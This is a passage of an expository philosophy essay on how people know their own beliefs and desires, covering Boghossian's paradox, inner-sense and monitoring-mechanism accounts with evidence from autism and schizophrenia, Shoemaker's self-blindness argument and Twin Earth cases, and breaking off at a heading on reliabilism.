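# How we know our own beliefs and desires: observation, reliability without reasons, and inference

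## What has to be explained about knowing one's own beliefs and desires

In philosophy, "self-knowledge" usually means knowledge of one's own present mental states, such as knowing that one believes it is raining or that one wants a beer. It does not include knowing one's height or weight, as Alex Byrne remarks in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). Since Descartes, most philosophers have thought that self-knowledge differs markedly from knowledge of the external world, including other people's minds, but they have not agreed on what the difference is.

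Suppose Nora believes that Sacramento is the capital of California. If someone asks her whether she believes this, she can answer at once, and she will almost certainly be right. She can also know that her friend Luis believes it, but for that she needs evidence. Perhaps she heard him correct a tourist who said Los Angeles, or she knows that he grew up in Fresno and infers that he learned it at school. Nora has corrected a few tourists herself, but she normally doesn't use such evidence to tell what she believes. When she says or silently judges that she believes Sacramento is the capital, she makes a self-ascription, which is a judgement or statement that one has a certain mental state. The puzzle is how self-ascriptions like hers can be knowledge when she seems to do so little to arrive at them.

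The puzzle concerns what Nora believes, not why she believes it. People are often poor judges of why they think or act as they do. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers explained why they had picked one pair of stockings over others. Position had influenced their choice, but they denied this even when the experimenters suggested it. Yet Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010).

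### Standing attitudes and occurrent judgements

Most contemporary philosophers treat a belief as an attitude to a proposition, which is roughly whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, express the same proposition. A desire is a different attitude that can have the same kind of object. A self-ascription can therefore be wrong in two ways. Nora might mistake the attitude, thinking she believes something that she only hopes, or she might mistake its content, which is the proposition she believes or hopes.

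Nora still believes that Sacramento is the capital while she is asleep. A belief or desire that someone has even when thinking of something else is a standing attitude. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. She may be consciously thinking so as she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, and for the rest of the day it is a standing belief. On the usual view, standing attitudes consist at least partly in dispositions. Someone who wants lemonade tends to go to the refrigerator if she believes there is some in it, and tends to feel happy at the prospect of drinking it. Someone who believes there is lemonade in the refrigerator will be surprised to find the refrigerator empty.

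An occurrent judgement, by contrast, is an event that happens at a particular time. Byrne, in *Introspection and Evidence*, notes that philosophers who accept such events treat them as the mental counterpart of assertion, so that judging that Saturn has rings is saying so to oneself. He adds that the notion is odd from an everyday standpoint. "Are you judging that Saturn has rings?" is not an ordinary question in the way that "Do you believe that Saturn has rings?" is, and a person could sensibly answer no to the first and yes to the second.

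This matters because an explanation that works for one may fail for the other. A person can notice a passing thought as it occurs. Paul Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), which many later accounts try to answer, gives the example of someone who thinks "If she says that one more time, I'm leaving" and is immediately aware that she thought it. Nora's belief about Sacramento is different. She had it all last week, when she thought about nothing to do with California, and if it consists largely in how she is disposed to reason and act, it is not obvious what there is for her to notice. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, assesses one popular method of self-ascription and reaches different verdicts for occurrent and standing beliefs. When people ask one another what they believe or want, they are mostly asking about standing attitudes, so an account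 that covered only occurrent judgements would leave out most of what people want explained.

Desires are often harder to know than beliefs, though a person who wants a beer generally knows it. Byrne borrows a harder case from the philosopher Krista Lawlor, in which Katherine wonders whether she wants another child. Putting away clothes that her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When she learns that an acquaintance is pregnant, she notices an emotion that could be envy. Either reaction might come from a real longing or from an idle daydream, and she has to work out which.

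Katherine's difficulty is probably due partly to the fact that a desire shows itself in feelings as well as in action, and the feelings may be spread over months and conflict with each other. She also can't answer her question the way Nora can. Nora can think about California, and once she has settled that Sacramento is the capital, she doesn't wonder whether she believes it (Gareth Evans made the same observation about expecting a third world war). Katherine could settle every factual question about having a second child, and even conclude that it would be a good thing, and still not know whether she wants one.

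### Privileged and peculiar access

Nora's knowledge of her own belief seems to differ from her knowledge of Luis's in how secure it is and in how she gets it. Philosophers say that she has privileged access to her mind if she knows it more securely than other people do. She has peculiar access if she has a way of knowing her own mind that she cannot use to know anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) uses "privileged access" for both features, but it is better to keep them apart because an account might explain one and not the other.

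Privileged access is comparative, and Byrne stresses how little it demands. In his example, a novice astronomer is bad at knowing whether he sees a planet because he mistakes the pole star for Venus. He is likely to be even worse at knowing whether a colleague sees one, since her eyes may be closed or her telescope may point elsewhere. So he has privileged access to what he sees even though he is often wrong about it. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, makes the stronger claim that beliefs about one's own mind are also more likely to be knowledge than beliefs about everyday objects. The contrast between Nora and Luis requires only the weaker comparison with beliefs about other people's minds, and only as a general tendency. Winokur (2022) writes that self-knowledge seems to be privileged and peculiar "systematically (though not universally)".

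Neither privileged access nor peculiar access entails the other. Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that people know themselves better than they know others, where they do, because they are always present to observe their own behaviour. If that were the whole story, Nora would have privileged access without peculiar access, because she would be using Luis's method with more data. Conversely, a method that works only on oneself might be a bad method, even if it requires no evidence. Donald Davidson once argued that because people usually know what they believe without using evidence, their sincere statements about it escape the failings of conclusions based on evidence. Byrne replies with the example of a clairvoyant to whom the winners of horse races simply occur. The clairvoyant consults no evidence and sometimes knows the winner, but he might still be mistaken most of the time. Byrne does think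 that peculiar access explains privileged access, but the explanation has to include what is good about the method.

Descartes is usually credited with the much stronger claims that we are infallible and omniscient about our mental states. Someone is infallible about her mental states if she cannot be mistaken in thinking that she has them, and omniscient about them if having them is enough for knowing that she does. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge counts against both claims. Kate trusts her mother, but she believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. So she has a false belief about her own attitude, and she does not know that she trusts her mother. An earlier version of the entry made the same point with a desire. Kate wants to live in the city but has not reflected enough to realise it, and she accepts a friend's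 mistaken view of what she wants.

A defender of infallibility can reply that Kate relied on somebody else's testimony, and that the claim covers only self-ascriptions made in the first-person way. Descartes thought that even these required great care. The restricted claim has some appeal for pain, and Boghossian allows that it may be true of sensations. But he finds it unconvincing for beliefs and desires, because self-deception would make no sense if people could not be wrong about them. Many philosophers also accept that there are unconscious beliefs and desires in roughly Freud's sense, which counts against omniscience. None of this threatens privileged or peculiar access. Kate can be wrong about her mother and still know most of what she believes better than her therapist does, and in a way that is not available to him.

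### Two doctrines called externalism

How much an account of self-knowledge has to explain depends on what knowledge requires. Boghossian uses "self-knowledge" to mean a justified true belief about one's own thoughts, and philosophers disagree about where justification comes from. Internalists about justification hold that what justifies a belief must be available from the believer's own standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes this as access, meaning that the person is, or can be, aware of the basis of the belief. Externalists deny that this is necessary. According to reliabilism, the best-known form of externalism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs.

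Boghossian illustrates the dispute with a case adapted from Laurence BonJour. Sam believes that he is clairvoyant, though he has no reason to think so and has some apparently good scientific evidence against it. One day he comes to believe, out of nowhere, that the President is in New York City. He keeps this belief even though news reports and apparently live television place the President in Washington. The reports are part of an official hoax, the President is in New York, and Sam's power is real and completely reliable in the circumstances. A simple reliabilist has to count Sam's belief as justified. The belief looks irrational to an internalist, because Sam ought to give it up given all the information he has.

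Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, observes that externalists can more easily explain why justified beliefs tend to be true. They have more trouble with the victim of a deceiving demon, whose experiences are exactly like those of an ordinary person and who seems just as justified in her beliefs, though nearly all of them are false. If reliabilism is right, Nora's belief that she believes Sacramento is the capital could be justified simply because something in her reliably produces it from her belief about Sacramento, whether or not she can say anything in support. An internalist will want to know what makes that further belief reasonable from her own point of view.

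Content externalism, a different doctrine with a similar name, is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam argued for it by imagining a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of someone on Earth. The duplicate grew up in a place that seems the same, but the liquid in its lakes and swimming pools is another substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. When the person on Earth thinks about water, Putnam argued, the duplicate thinks about something else, which philosophers call "twater". Tyler Burge argued similarly from social surroundings. If a community used the word "arthritis" for all rheumatoid ailments, a duplicate who grew up there and deferred to its usage would lack our concept of arthritis.

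Externalism about justification concerns what makes a belief justified, while externalism about content concerns what makes it the belief that it is, and a person can accept both, either or neither. The difference matters in reading Boghossian, who draws on each debate at a different point, as the University of Notre Dame lecture notes *Boghossian's argument that self-knowledge can be justified by neither inference nor introspection* (2004) show. His argument that inference leads to a regress assumes internalism about justification. His argument against inner observation relies on the view that a thought's content depends on its relations to other things, and content externalism is the most familiar version of that view.

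### Boghossian's three options

According to Boghossian, there are only three ways Nora could know that she believes that Sacramento is the capital. She could infer it from other things she believes, or she could know it directly, either by some kind of inner observation or on the basis of nothing.

If Nora relied on inference, she would know her own mind in the same general way she knows Luis's, though her evidence might be richer and might include things only she is aware of, such as what she silently says to herself. On the second option, observation, she detects the belief somewhat as she might detect a cup on the table. Boghossian uses "observation" broadly, to cover both traditional introspection and an unconscious scanner in the brain, so long as some internal monitoring capacity justifies the resulting beliefs.

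"Nothing" is the hardest of the three options to understand. Boghossian uses it to mean "nothing empirical", and one of his illustrations is the judgement "I am here now", which is true and justified whenever anyone thinks it, without any investigation. The slides for MIT's *topics in philosophy of mind* (2005) contain a fair complaint about the label. A person who sees a tomato may know that it is there without inferring this from evidence, so perceptual knowledge would also rest on nothing, which is presumably not what Boghossian had in mind. The border with observation is also unclear. If a scanner in Nora's brain simply produces a true self-ascription, then from her own standpoint she makes it for no reason, although Boghossian would classify the case as observation. The options therefore differ partly in what the subject has to go on and partly in what mechanism is at work, and these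 two criteria can classify the same case differently.

Boghossian argued that none of the three works. He presented this result as a paradox, in which apparently acceptable premises lead to an unacceptable conclusion, and wrote that he did not "seriously envisage that we do not know our own minds". He thought that too much else presupposes that we do, including the idea of acting intentionally. He ended the paper "confident that one of the options will work" but unable to say which.

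People may have several first-personal methods of knowing their own minds and use different ones for different states, as pluralists about self-knowledge hold. The existing theories lend this some support, since they often try to explain different things. Some philosophers mainly want to explain how we know our present experiences, others how we know our beliefs and intentions, which they regard as commitments. But pluralism gives a less unified explanation of what looks like a single phenomenon. A pluralist can recover part of the unity by holding that one method is more basic than the rest. For instance, Katherine might infer from her feelings that she wants another child, and know about the feelings in some more direct way.

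## Inner observation of beliefs and desires

One way Nora might know her beliefs directly is by detecting them. John Locke gave this idea its traditional name in 1689, when he wrote that everyone has a source of ideas "wholly in himself". He said this source has nothing to do with external objects, but is so much like a sense that it "might properly enough be call'd internal Sense". Philosophers now use "inner sense" for any supposed mechanism that detects one's own mental states much as perception detects external things.

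Locke's comparison leaves open what does the detecting. David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher who thought that the mind is the brain, answered in the 1960s that it is a "self-scanning process" that takes a mental state as input and produces a belief that one is in that state. Nora need not feel anything while this happens or know that she has a scanner. This account fits reliabilism, and defenders of inner sense tend to be externalists about justification.

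The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge points out two differences between introspection and perception. Introspection has no organ comparable to the eyes or ears. And seeing a cup involves having a visual experience, whereas nobody supposes that Nora recognises her belief about Sacramento by some inner sensation it gives her. The causal structure is still similar, because her belief is distinct from her awareness of it, and the process by which the belief causes the awareness could fail. According to a rival tradition, usually associated with Bertrand Russell, there is no such gap between at least some mental states and our awareness of them. On that view, a pain is simply present to the person who has it. This is much more plausible for pains than for beliefs that people keep while they sleep.

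On Armstrong's view, Nora's access to her own beliefs is unique to her only because her scanner happens to scan her own brain. With the right connection, it could scan Luis's brain, and she would then know what he believes without inference. Armstrong accepted this odd consequence. It involves no obvious contradiction, though some readers will take it as a refutation of his view. Inner sense appeals to people partly because it makes minds less exceptional. Most of the leading arguments that the mind is not physical start from the claim that we know our minds in a radically different way from how we know physical things, and a scanner would undermine that claim.

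### The monitoring mechanism

*Reading One's Own Mind*, by the philosophers Nichols and Stich, gives the most explicit description of such a process. They picture the mind as containing two stores, the Belief Box and the Desire Box. Someone believes that Socrates was an Athenian if a representation with that content is in their Belief Box, and wants it to be sunny tomorrow if a representation with that content is in their Desire Box. The boxes stand for causal roles, not places in the brain. A representation is in the Belief Box if it has the causes and effects typical of beliefs, meaning that perception or inference produces it and practical reasoning uses it to work out how to get what the person wants.

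Nichols and Stich add one component to this picture, the monitoring mechanism. Suppose a tourist asks Nora whether she believes that Sacramento is the capital of California. When activated, the mechanism copies the representation *Sacramento is the capital of California* from her Belief Box, embeds the copy in the schema *I believe that ___*, and puts the result back in the Belief Box, where she can report it or reason from it. Nora now has a belief about herself in addition to her original belief about California.

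The mechanism works in much the same way for desires. It copies a representation from the Desire Box, embeds it in *I desire that ___*, and places the result in the Belief Box, because the result is a belief about a desire. Their 2003 book *Mindreading*, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, allows that a "distinct but entirely parallel mechanism" might handle desires.

They call the mechanism "trivial to implement", which seems right as far as the copying goes, since copying a representation does not require understanding its content or consulting Nora's behaviour. Because the self-ascription reuses the representation it is about, Nora is also unlikely to be mistaken about what she believes and think, for example, that she believes San Francisco is the capital.

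The monitoring mechanism only detects mental states. Nichols and Stich assign reasoning about those states, such as explaining why someone acted as he did, to a separate body of psychological knowledge called a theory of mind, which people use on themselves as well as on others. Nichols and Stich can therefore accept the kind of evidence that Nisbett and Wilson collected. In an experiment from 1966, Nisbett and a colleague gave people a placebo and told some of them that it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach. Those people put up with stronger electric shocks, but most of them denied that what they had heard about the drug made any difference. They were wrong about why they had tolerated the shocks, but on Nichols and Stich's account people use their theory of mind to explain their behavior, not the monitoring mechanism.

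When Nichols and Stich wrote, the main rival view in psychology was that people use a theory of mind to detect their own mental states as well as other people's. In the simplest version, Nora works out what she believes from her own behaviour and whatever else she remembers about herself. Nichols and Stich reply that people can report a great deal about their own thinking while sitting still. In one study they cite, subjects saw two letters, such as R and P, and had to say whether they were in alphabetical order. Asked how they had done it, the subjects reported running through a stretch of the alphabet, and their reaction times correlated with the number of letters they recalled. They could not have learned this by watching their own behaviour. But reciting letters in one's head is inner speech, and a broader version of the rival view could allow people to use inner speech as evidence. The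 experiment is therefore strong evidence against the behavioural version but hardly any evidence against the broader one.

Nichols and Stich also allow that a theory of mind sometimes produces self-ascriptions of its own. In Kate's case, from the previous section, her monitoring mechanism might produce the belief that she trusts her mother while her theory of mind, working from what the therapist told her, produces the belief that she does not. Nichols and Stich consider it an open empirical question which belief then guides what she says.

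### Telling a belief from a desire

The mechanism copies a state's content but not its attitude. The same representation, *it will be sunny tomorrow*, could be in either box, so the copy alone doesn't determine whether the mechanism should add "I believe" or "I desire". The mechanism has to respond to which box the copy came from. That would be easy if the boxes were places, but they are shorthand for patterns of cause and effect, and at any given moment most of the effects have not happened. The mechanism therefore has to respond to some present feature of the state that indicates what those effects would be.

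This problem is probably not fatal. Practical reasoning has to treat beliefs and desires differently, so the brain must already distinguish them somehow, and whatever does so might also direct the monitoring mechanism. Separate mechanisms, each connected to a single store, would be enough. But intentions, hopes, fears and imaginings would need the same sorting, so only the easier half of the job would be "trivial".

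In 1993 Alvin Goldman argued that a system that classifies mental states must use properties the states have in themselves at the time, rather than their relations or tendencies. He thought feelings were the best candidates. People plausibly recognise headaches and itches by how they feel, and he suggested that they might recognise attitudes the same way, since doubt, surprise and disappointment also seem to feel like something.

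Nichols and Stich distinguish two ways of taking this. The feeling may reveal only the attitude, so that Nora can tell that she has a belief but not which belief. Goldman then hasn't explained how she knows the content. Or the feeling may reveal the content as well. Goldman gave some support for this with an example from Keith Gunderson. If Nora overhears someone say "I'm off to the bank", she may wonder whether he is going fishing or making a deposit, but when she says it herself she doesn't have to wonder. Nichols and Stich reply that this shows that she has some way of knowing what she means, but that it need not be a feeling. They add that believing that 17 is prime feels no different to them from believing that 19 is prime, and that neither feels like much at all.

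According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, by 2006 Goldman's account also had the mechanism redeploy the content of the original state. This repairs the more modest version, because the mechanism now copies the content and has to recognise only the attitude. It could recognise the attitude by a physical difference that the subject never notices, rather than by a feeling, although she would then have nothing to base the self-ascription on. An account of this kind also predicts that people will sometimes get the content right and the attitude wrong.

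Inner observation explains Katherine's case less well. If a mechanism detects desires as easily as beliefs, it is unclear why she needs months to find out whether she wants another child. A defender could say that she has several conflicting desires, or that she has not yet formed a settled one. Either might be true, but the mechanism gives us no reason to expect desires to be harder to know than beliefs.

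### Evidence from children, autism and schizophrenia

If one mechanism detects a person's own mental states and something else detects other people's, children might acquire the two abilities at different ages, and illness might damage either one alone. Nichols and Stich argue that both happen.

Nichols and Stich were answering the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff, who claimed that children come to understand their own minds and other people's in parallel. The best evidence for this claim comes from an experiment with a candy box. A child looks inside, finds pencils, and then has to say what another child, Nicky, will think is in the box and what she herself thought before she looked. Children who were wrong about Nicky tended to be wrong about themselves too, saying they had thought the box held pencils. This seems to count against an inborn monitor. Nichols and Stich point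 out that the question about herself concerns a past belief, and suggest that the child's faint memory of her earlier self-ascription is overridden by a mistaken conclusion from her immature theory of mind.

An experiment by Tim German and Alan Leslie supports this explanation, which would otherwise be a convenient excuse. Children hid a biscuit and later searched for it in the wrong place, because it had been moved while they were behind a screen. Some then watched a video of their own search, while others watched another child make the same mistake. The children who watched themselves were much more likely to say that the searcher had had a false belief.

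In other tests, three-year-olds did better on questions about themselves than on questions about others, even without help remembering. They did well when researchers asked whether they knew what was in a box, and significantly worse on almost the same question about someone else who had or had not looked inside. In a study by Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter, three-year-olds looked at a drawing of a turtle and then changed seats, so that a turtle that had appeared to be standing on its feet now appeared to be lying on its back, or the reverse. Seventy-five per cent could say how it had looked from the first seat. In an earlier study, only 33 to 50 per cent could say how it looked to a person across the table.

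These results are harder to explain if children use one method and the same kind of evidence in both cases than if they use one method but have better evidence about themselves. A child who has just sat in the first seat remembers seeing the turtle from there, and has no such memory of the other person's view. In *How we know our own minds*, Peter Carruthers (2009), the best-known critic of inner sense for attitudes, argues that the developmental data do not help settle the dispute, and for most of these tests that seems right. He holds that people know their own attitudes by applying to themselves the capacity they use to read other minds.

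The clinical evidence looks more promising because it seems to include a double dissociation, in which some patients lose one ability but keep the other, and other patients show the reverse. Many autistic people have trouble working out what others believe. In a well-known 1985 study, autistic children averaging about 12 years old failed a test of this ability, while children with Down's syndrome, matched for mental age, did quite well. Yet autistic people can often describe their own inner lives. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and his colleagues gave beepers to three adults with Asperger's syndrome and asked them to write down what they were experiencing when each beep sounded. One of them, Robert, reported "trying to figure out" why a new key did not work. He was picturing the key in the lock and could see the levers inside move as it turned.

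Nichols and Stich conclude that autism damages the theory of mind and spares the monitoring mechanism, but these three people are weak evidence for that. All of them could pass simple tests of understanding other minds. Peter, who did worst on the harder tests, was also the one who could not manage the beeper task, as we would expect if people used a single system to understand themselves and others. He could, however, discuss his current experience in an interview. Nichols and Stich compare him to someone who can see a rare bird in front of him but doesn't mention it because he knows nothing about birds. They may be right, but if their theory fits Peter as easily as Robert, neither case is a strong test of it. Besides, much of what Robert reported was a visual image, and Carruthers agrees that people can introspect images, denying only that they can introspect attitudes.

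Nichols and Stich look to schizophrenia for the other half of the dissociation. Some patients feel that an outside force controls their actions or interferes with their thoughts. One said that their fingers picked up a pen but that "what they do is nothing to do with me". The psychologist Christopher Frith first attributed these symptoms to a failure to monitor one's own intentions, and later to a defective theory of mind. But Frith and Rhiannon Corcoran then found that patients with these symptoms answered questions about other people's minds quite well. In another of Hurlburt's studies, two of four patients with schizophrenia could not describe their inner experience while they had symptoms. Nichols and Stich infer that in such patients the monitor has broken down but the theory of mind still works.

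This inference is weaker than the one about autism. A person who feels that something else is moving her hand may have lost her sense of controlling the movement without losing her knowledge of what she intends. Someone in an acute psychotic state might fail to describe her experience for many reasons. One patient whom Nichols and Stich quote can still self-ascribe a thought, since the patient says, "I am thinking about my mother", just before describing how the thoughts were sucked out of their head.

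Carruthers rejects both halves of the dissociation, and he returned to autism and schizophrenia in his reply to commentators, *Mindreading underlies metacognition* (2009). His more general argument concerns confabulation. In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), he cites many studies in which people sincerely attribute to themselves thoughts that they almost certainly never had, and says that these force Nichols, Stich and Goldman to accept two methods of self-ascription. Nichols and Stich had already left room for two, as Kate's case shows. So confabulation weakens one reason for believing in the monitoring mechanism, but does not refute it. If people often cannot tell that they are interpreting themselves, then the speed and apparent ease of a self-ascription are poor evidence that a monitor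 produced it.

### Could a rational being be self-blind?

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker thought that inner sense was the wrong model whatever the experiments showed. A blind person can be perfectly rational even though she lacks some information that sighted people have, and she can get part of it by asking them. If self-knowledge came from something like a sense, someone could also be "self-blind". She would be rational and intelligent, have ordinary beliefs and desires, and understand what beliefs and desires are, but she could not know her own in the first-person way. She could learn about them only as Luis might, by observing what she does. Shoemaker argued that such a person is impossible, and that self-knowledge therefore does not come from anything like a sense.

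His reason is roughly that a self-blind person would behave exactly like everyone else. Suppose that Nora is self-blind. She believes that Sacramento is the capital, and will say so if asked. Now someone asks whether she *believes* that it is. Since she is rational and understands what belief is, she sees that it would be absurd to say "Sacramento is the capital, but I don't believe it" (G. E. Moore first drew attention to sentences like this), so she says yes. Similarly, if she wants a beer and understands that barmen respond to what customers want, saying "I want a beer" is a sensible way to get one. With enough intelligence, she will make the right self-ascription whenever one is called for, and it is hard to see on what grounds anyone could deny that she knows what she believes and wants.

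An obvious objection is that Nora, who is self-blind, could use the right words without knowing what she believes. Nichols and Stich point out, in another context, that "I believe that it's raining" is often just a cautious way of saying that it is raining. Nora might have learned to say "I believe" whenever she was ready to assert something, and her answers would then show only that she knows about Sacramento. Shoemaker could reply that she will also say "I believe it, but I may be wrong", and will look for further evidence when much depends on the answer. The more she does this, the less plausible it is that she is talking only about California and not about her own beliefs.

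Amy Kind made a different reply in 2003. Even if Shoemaker is right that every rational being with the relevant concepts can know its own attitudes, that does not settle how it knows them. It might know them by inner sense, if being rational requires a working inner sense. For instance, a rational being has to be able to notice that two of its beliefs conflict and give one up, and perhaps it cannot do that without monitoring them. A being whose inner sense was broken would then be self-blind, but it would also be less than fully rational, so Shoemaker's conclusion would stand.

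Kind's reply seems to show that the argument doesn't refute inner sense in general, but it helps Nichols and Stich less. On their account the monitor is a separate component that ordinary reasoning about the world doesn't pass through, so they have no evident reason to deny that it could break down and leave the person's rationality intact. They have to say that self-blindness is possible and that Shoemaker is wrong about what Nora would know. The patients with schizophrenia they discuss can't settle the matter, since Shoemaker was talking only about rational beings. Shoemaker also went further than his argument requires. He held that in a rational person with the right concepts, believing something already involves believing that one believes it.

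### Coins, mints and Twin Earth

Boghossian's objection would apply even to an inner sense that everyone had and that never broke down. Nichols and Stich set such objections aside, calling the puzzles about content externalism "largely orthogonal" to their questions about mechanisms. But their account is meant to explain how people make accurate self-ascriptions, and Boghossian asks whether anyone could *know* a thought's content by looking inward, given what determines that content.

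The argument in *Content and Self-Knowledge* depends on a principle about relational properties, which a thing has because of how it is related to other things. Boghossian says that nobody can tell that an object has such a property merely by inspecting it. Inspection reveals at most what the object is like in itself, which is not enough to establish its relations. So if the content of a thought depends on the thought's relations to other things, inspecting the thought will not reveal its content.

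People recognise dimes at a glance, even though being a dime is a relational matter that depends on economic and social arrangements. Boghossian answers this apparent counterexample by saying that they can do so only because a dime's value goes with features of the coin itself, such as its size and the words "ten cents" on it. If a country's coins were all exactly alike in metal, shape, size and design, but those from one mint were worth five cents and those from another ten, no one could tell a coin's value just by looking at it. They would also need to know something about its history.

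According to Boghossian, thoughts are like the coins in that country, since no feature of a thought in itself reliably correlates with its content. Even recognising an ordinary dime would be a bad model for self-knowledge, because a person infers the dime's value from its appearance and what he knows about money, and Boghossian has already said that we don't know our thoughts by inference. If thinking consists in having sentences in a language of thought, the shape of an inner sentence might correlate with its meaning, as the inscription on a dime does with its value. Boghossian sets this exception aside because he considers the language of thought hypothesis too contentious to assume.

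Boghossian rejects a quicker argument based on content externalism. According to this argument, Nora can know that she is thinking about water only if she knows that she is not thinking about twater, which would require her to investigate the liquid around her. But a person can know by looking that he has a dime in his hand even if he couldn't tell it from every conceivable counterfeit. He has to rule out only the relevant alternatives, and counterfeits are not relevant where there are none around. Similarly, people do not normally have to rule out twater.

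His slower argument describes a case where they do. Suppose that Twin Earth exists, and that something moves a man, S, back and forth between the two planets without his noticing. Each stay lasts long enough for him to acquire the local concepts and lose the previous ones. On Earth he has the concept of arthritis, and on Twin Earth he acquires the broader concept from Burge's example, which Boghossian calls "tharthritis". One day on Twin Earth he has a thought that he would express as "I have arthritis". It might have been a thought about arthritis instead, and the switches make that alternative relevant. It is relevant even though S doesn't know about the switches, just as the possibility of a counterfeit is relevant for the owner of a genuine dime who has never heard of the forgers in his town. S could rule out the alternative only by reasoning from evidence about his surroundings, and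 he has none. Boghossian concludes that S does not know what he is thinking even while he is thinking it.

The appeal to relevant alternatives does not refute this argument, but it limits how far it reaches. Nobody is moving Nora between planets, so the argument leaves her knowledge of her own thoughts where it was. (Milder cases might be fairly common, for example among people who move between countries where the same word has slightly different uses.)

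Boghossian can make this argument without Twin Earth. Suppose content externalism is false and a thought's content depends only on what happens inside the thinker. The usual proposal is then that the content depends on the thought's causal role, meaning how perception produces it and how it interacts with other thoughts to produce behaviour. Thoughts about water have a different causal role from thoughts about gin. But causal role is relational too, and as Hume observed, nobody can discover what a thing causes just by inspecting it, without watching what it does over time. To know by inner observation that she is thinking about water, Nora would have to tell that her thought has the water role and not the gin role. Gin is always a relevant alternative to water, even if there is no second planet for Nora to be switched to.

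An older reply denies that knowing a content requires knowing what fixes it. Tyler Burge and John Heil argued in 1988 that a person can recognise a state without identifying the relations that make it the state it is. In *Content and Self-Knowledge* Boghossian agrees with the general point. Whether a coin is round depends on the arrangement of the molecules at its edge, but he can see that it is round without knowing anything about molecules. But he says his principle concerns only what mere inspection can reveal.

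But much then depends on what counts as inspection. Suppose that, in the country with identical coins, a clerk stands at the door of the ten-cent mint and drops every coin that comes out into a bag marked "ten cents". He learns nothing from looking at the coins, but the label is right every time because of where he is standing. An inner scanner could work like this, responding to a state because of how the state is connected to the rest of the mind. Boghossian's principle is hard to dispute for a man looking at a coin, but it is much less obvious for unconscious brain scanners, which he also wants it to cover.

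The mechanism that Nichols and Stich describe handles content even better, because it copies the representation without having to identify its content. On Twin Earth, S's mechanism copies a representation about tharthritis and produces the true belief that he believes he has tharthritis. This assumes that the copy keeps the content of the original, which is plausible because both belong to the same thinker in the same surroundings. (Burge's self-verifying judgements are made true in a similar way, by containing the thoughts they are about.) But copying the content doesn't determine whether the original state is a belief or a desire. That is largely a matter of the state's causal role, and to get it right the mechanism has to rely on being connected to the right kind of state.

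Boghossian doubts that truth secured in this way amounts to knowledge. Tomorrow, he says, S will be unable to tell whether today's thought was about arthritis or tharthritis. He argues that someone who knows a thing today and forgets nothing by tomorrow still knows it tomorrow. Since we can stipulate that S forgets nothing, S must not know today what he is thinking either. But people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A man who knows that he has a dime in his hand may stop knowing it when he reads that the town is full of counterfeits, even if the report is false. If S has heard about the switches by tomorrow, he may have lost his knowledge in a similar way.

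A harder problem is that the clerk, whose labels are always right, has no reason to believe them if he has no idea where he is standing. To an internalist about justification, he resembles Sam the clairvoyant. So although Boghossian rests the coin argument on views about content, the argument seems to need internalism as well when it is used against a scanner. A reliabilist can accept everything Boghossian says about relational properties and still hold that Nora's scanner gives her knowledge.

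In 2004, David Pitt denied that thoughts are like the identical coins. We seem to know directly and securely what we are thinking, and he argued that the best explanation is that each thought has a distinctive phenomenal character, so that thinking that water is wet feels different from thinking that gin is. On this view, we can observe a thought's content directly. Pitt needs more than a correlation between feeling and content, because Boghossian would say that we inferred the content from the feeling, as with the dime. The phenomenal character has to be at least part of what makes the thought the thought it is. Pitt's view therefore counts against relational theories of content, rather than merely explaining how we could know our own thoughts if those theories were true.

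Nichols and Stich's complaint about 17 and 19 applies to Pitt as much as to Goldman, although philosophers' reports about whether thoughts have a feel vary too much to settle a great deal. S is a harder case for Pitt because nothing in S's experience changes when his concepts do, so S can't tell by feel whether he is thinking about arthritis or tharthritis. Pitt must either reject content externalism or concede that S doesn't know part of what he thinks. Pitt's proposal also covers only thoughts that are occurring, so Nora needs some other way of knowing her standing belief about Sacramento when the tourist asks.

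## Self-knowledge without reasons

If Nora says on the telephone that there is a cup on the table, a friend can ask how she can tell, and she can answer that she sees it. If she says she believes that Sacramento is the capital of California, the same question is odd. She might answer "I just do", and most people would ask nothing further. John McDowell thought that this refuted inner observation, because it always makes sense to ask how someone can tell what she claims to have observed. In *On Knowing Our Own Minds*, a review of a collection of papers on self-knowledge, McKinsey replies that this argument is too hasty. Believers in inner observation have always stressed that it is direct, so they can agree that it needs no further basis. Still, the oddness of the question suggests another kind of account, on which Nora knows that her self-ascription is true without having any reason for it.

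The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke called this the "no reasons" view. A reason here is a ground that makes a belief reasonable. As McKinsey points out, "reason" can also mean a cause, and a no-reasons account can allow that Nora's belief about Sacramento causes her to think she has it. Such an account denies only that she has a ground for thinking so. Peacocke contrasted it with the view that her reason is an inner perception that she believes Sacramento is the capital. He rejected both views because he thought a conscious judgement could itself be a reason for ascribing a belief to oneself.

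The lecture notes *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession* (2004) apply the label to reliabilism and to "constitutive" views, on which a belief about one's own mind is not independent of the fact it is about. The notes introduce the constitutive views through Tyler Burge's self-verifying judgements. Wright, Smith and Macdonald (2000), in *Introduction*, which opens the collection McKinsey reviewed, apply the label to Sydney Shoemaker's view. Reliabilism, Burge's proposal and Shoemaker's have little in common except that they leave out reasons, and an objection to one often does not apply to the others.

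### Reliabilism about self-ascriptions

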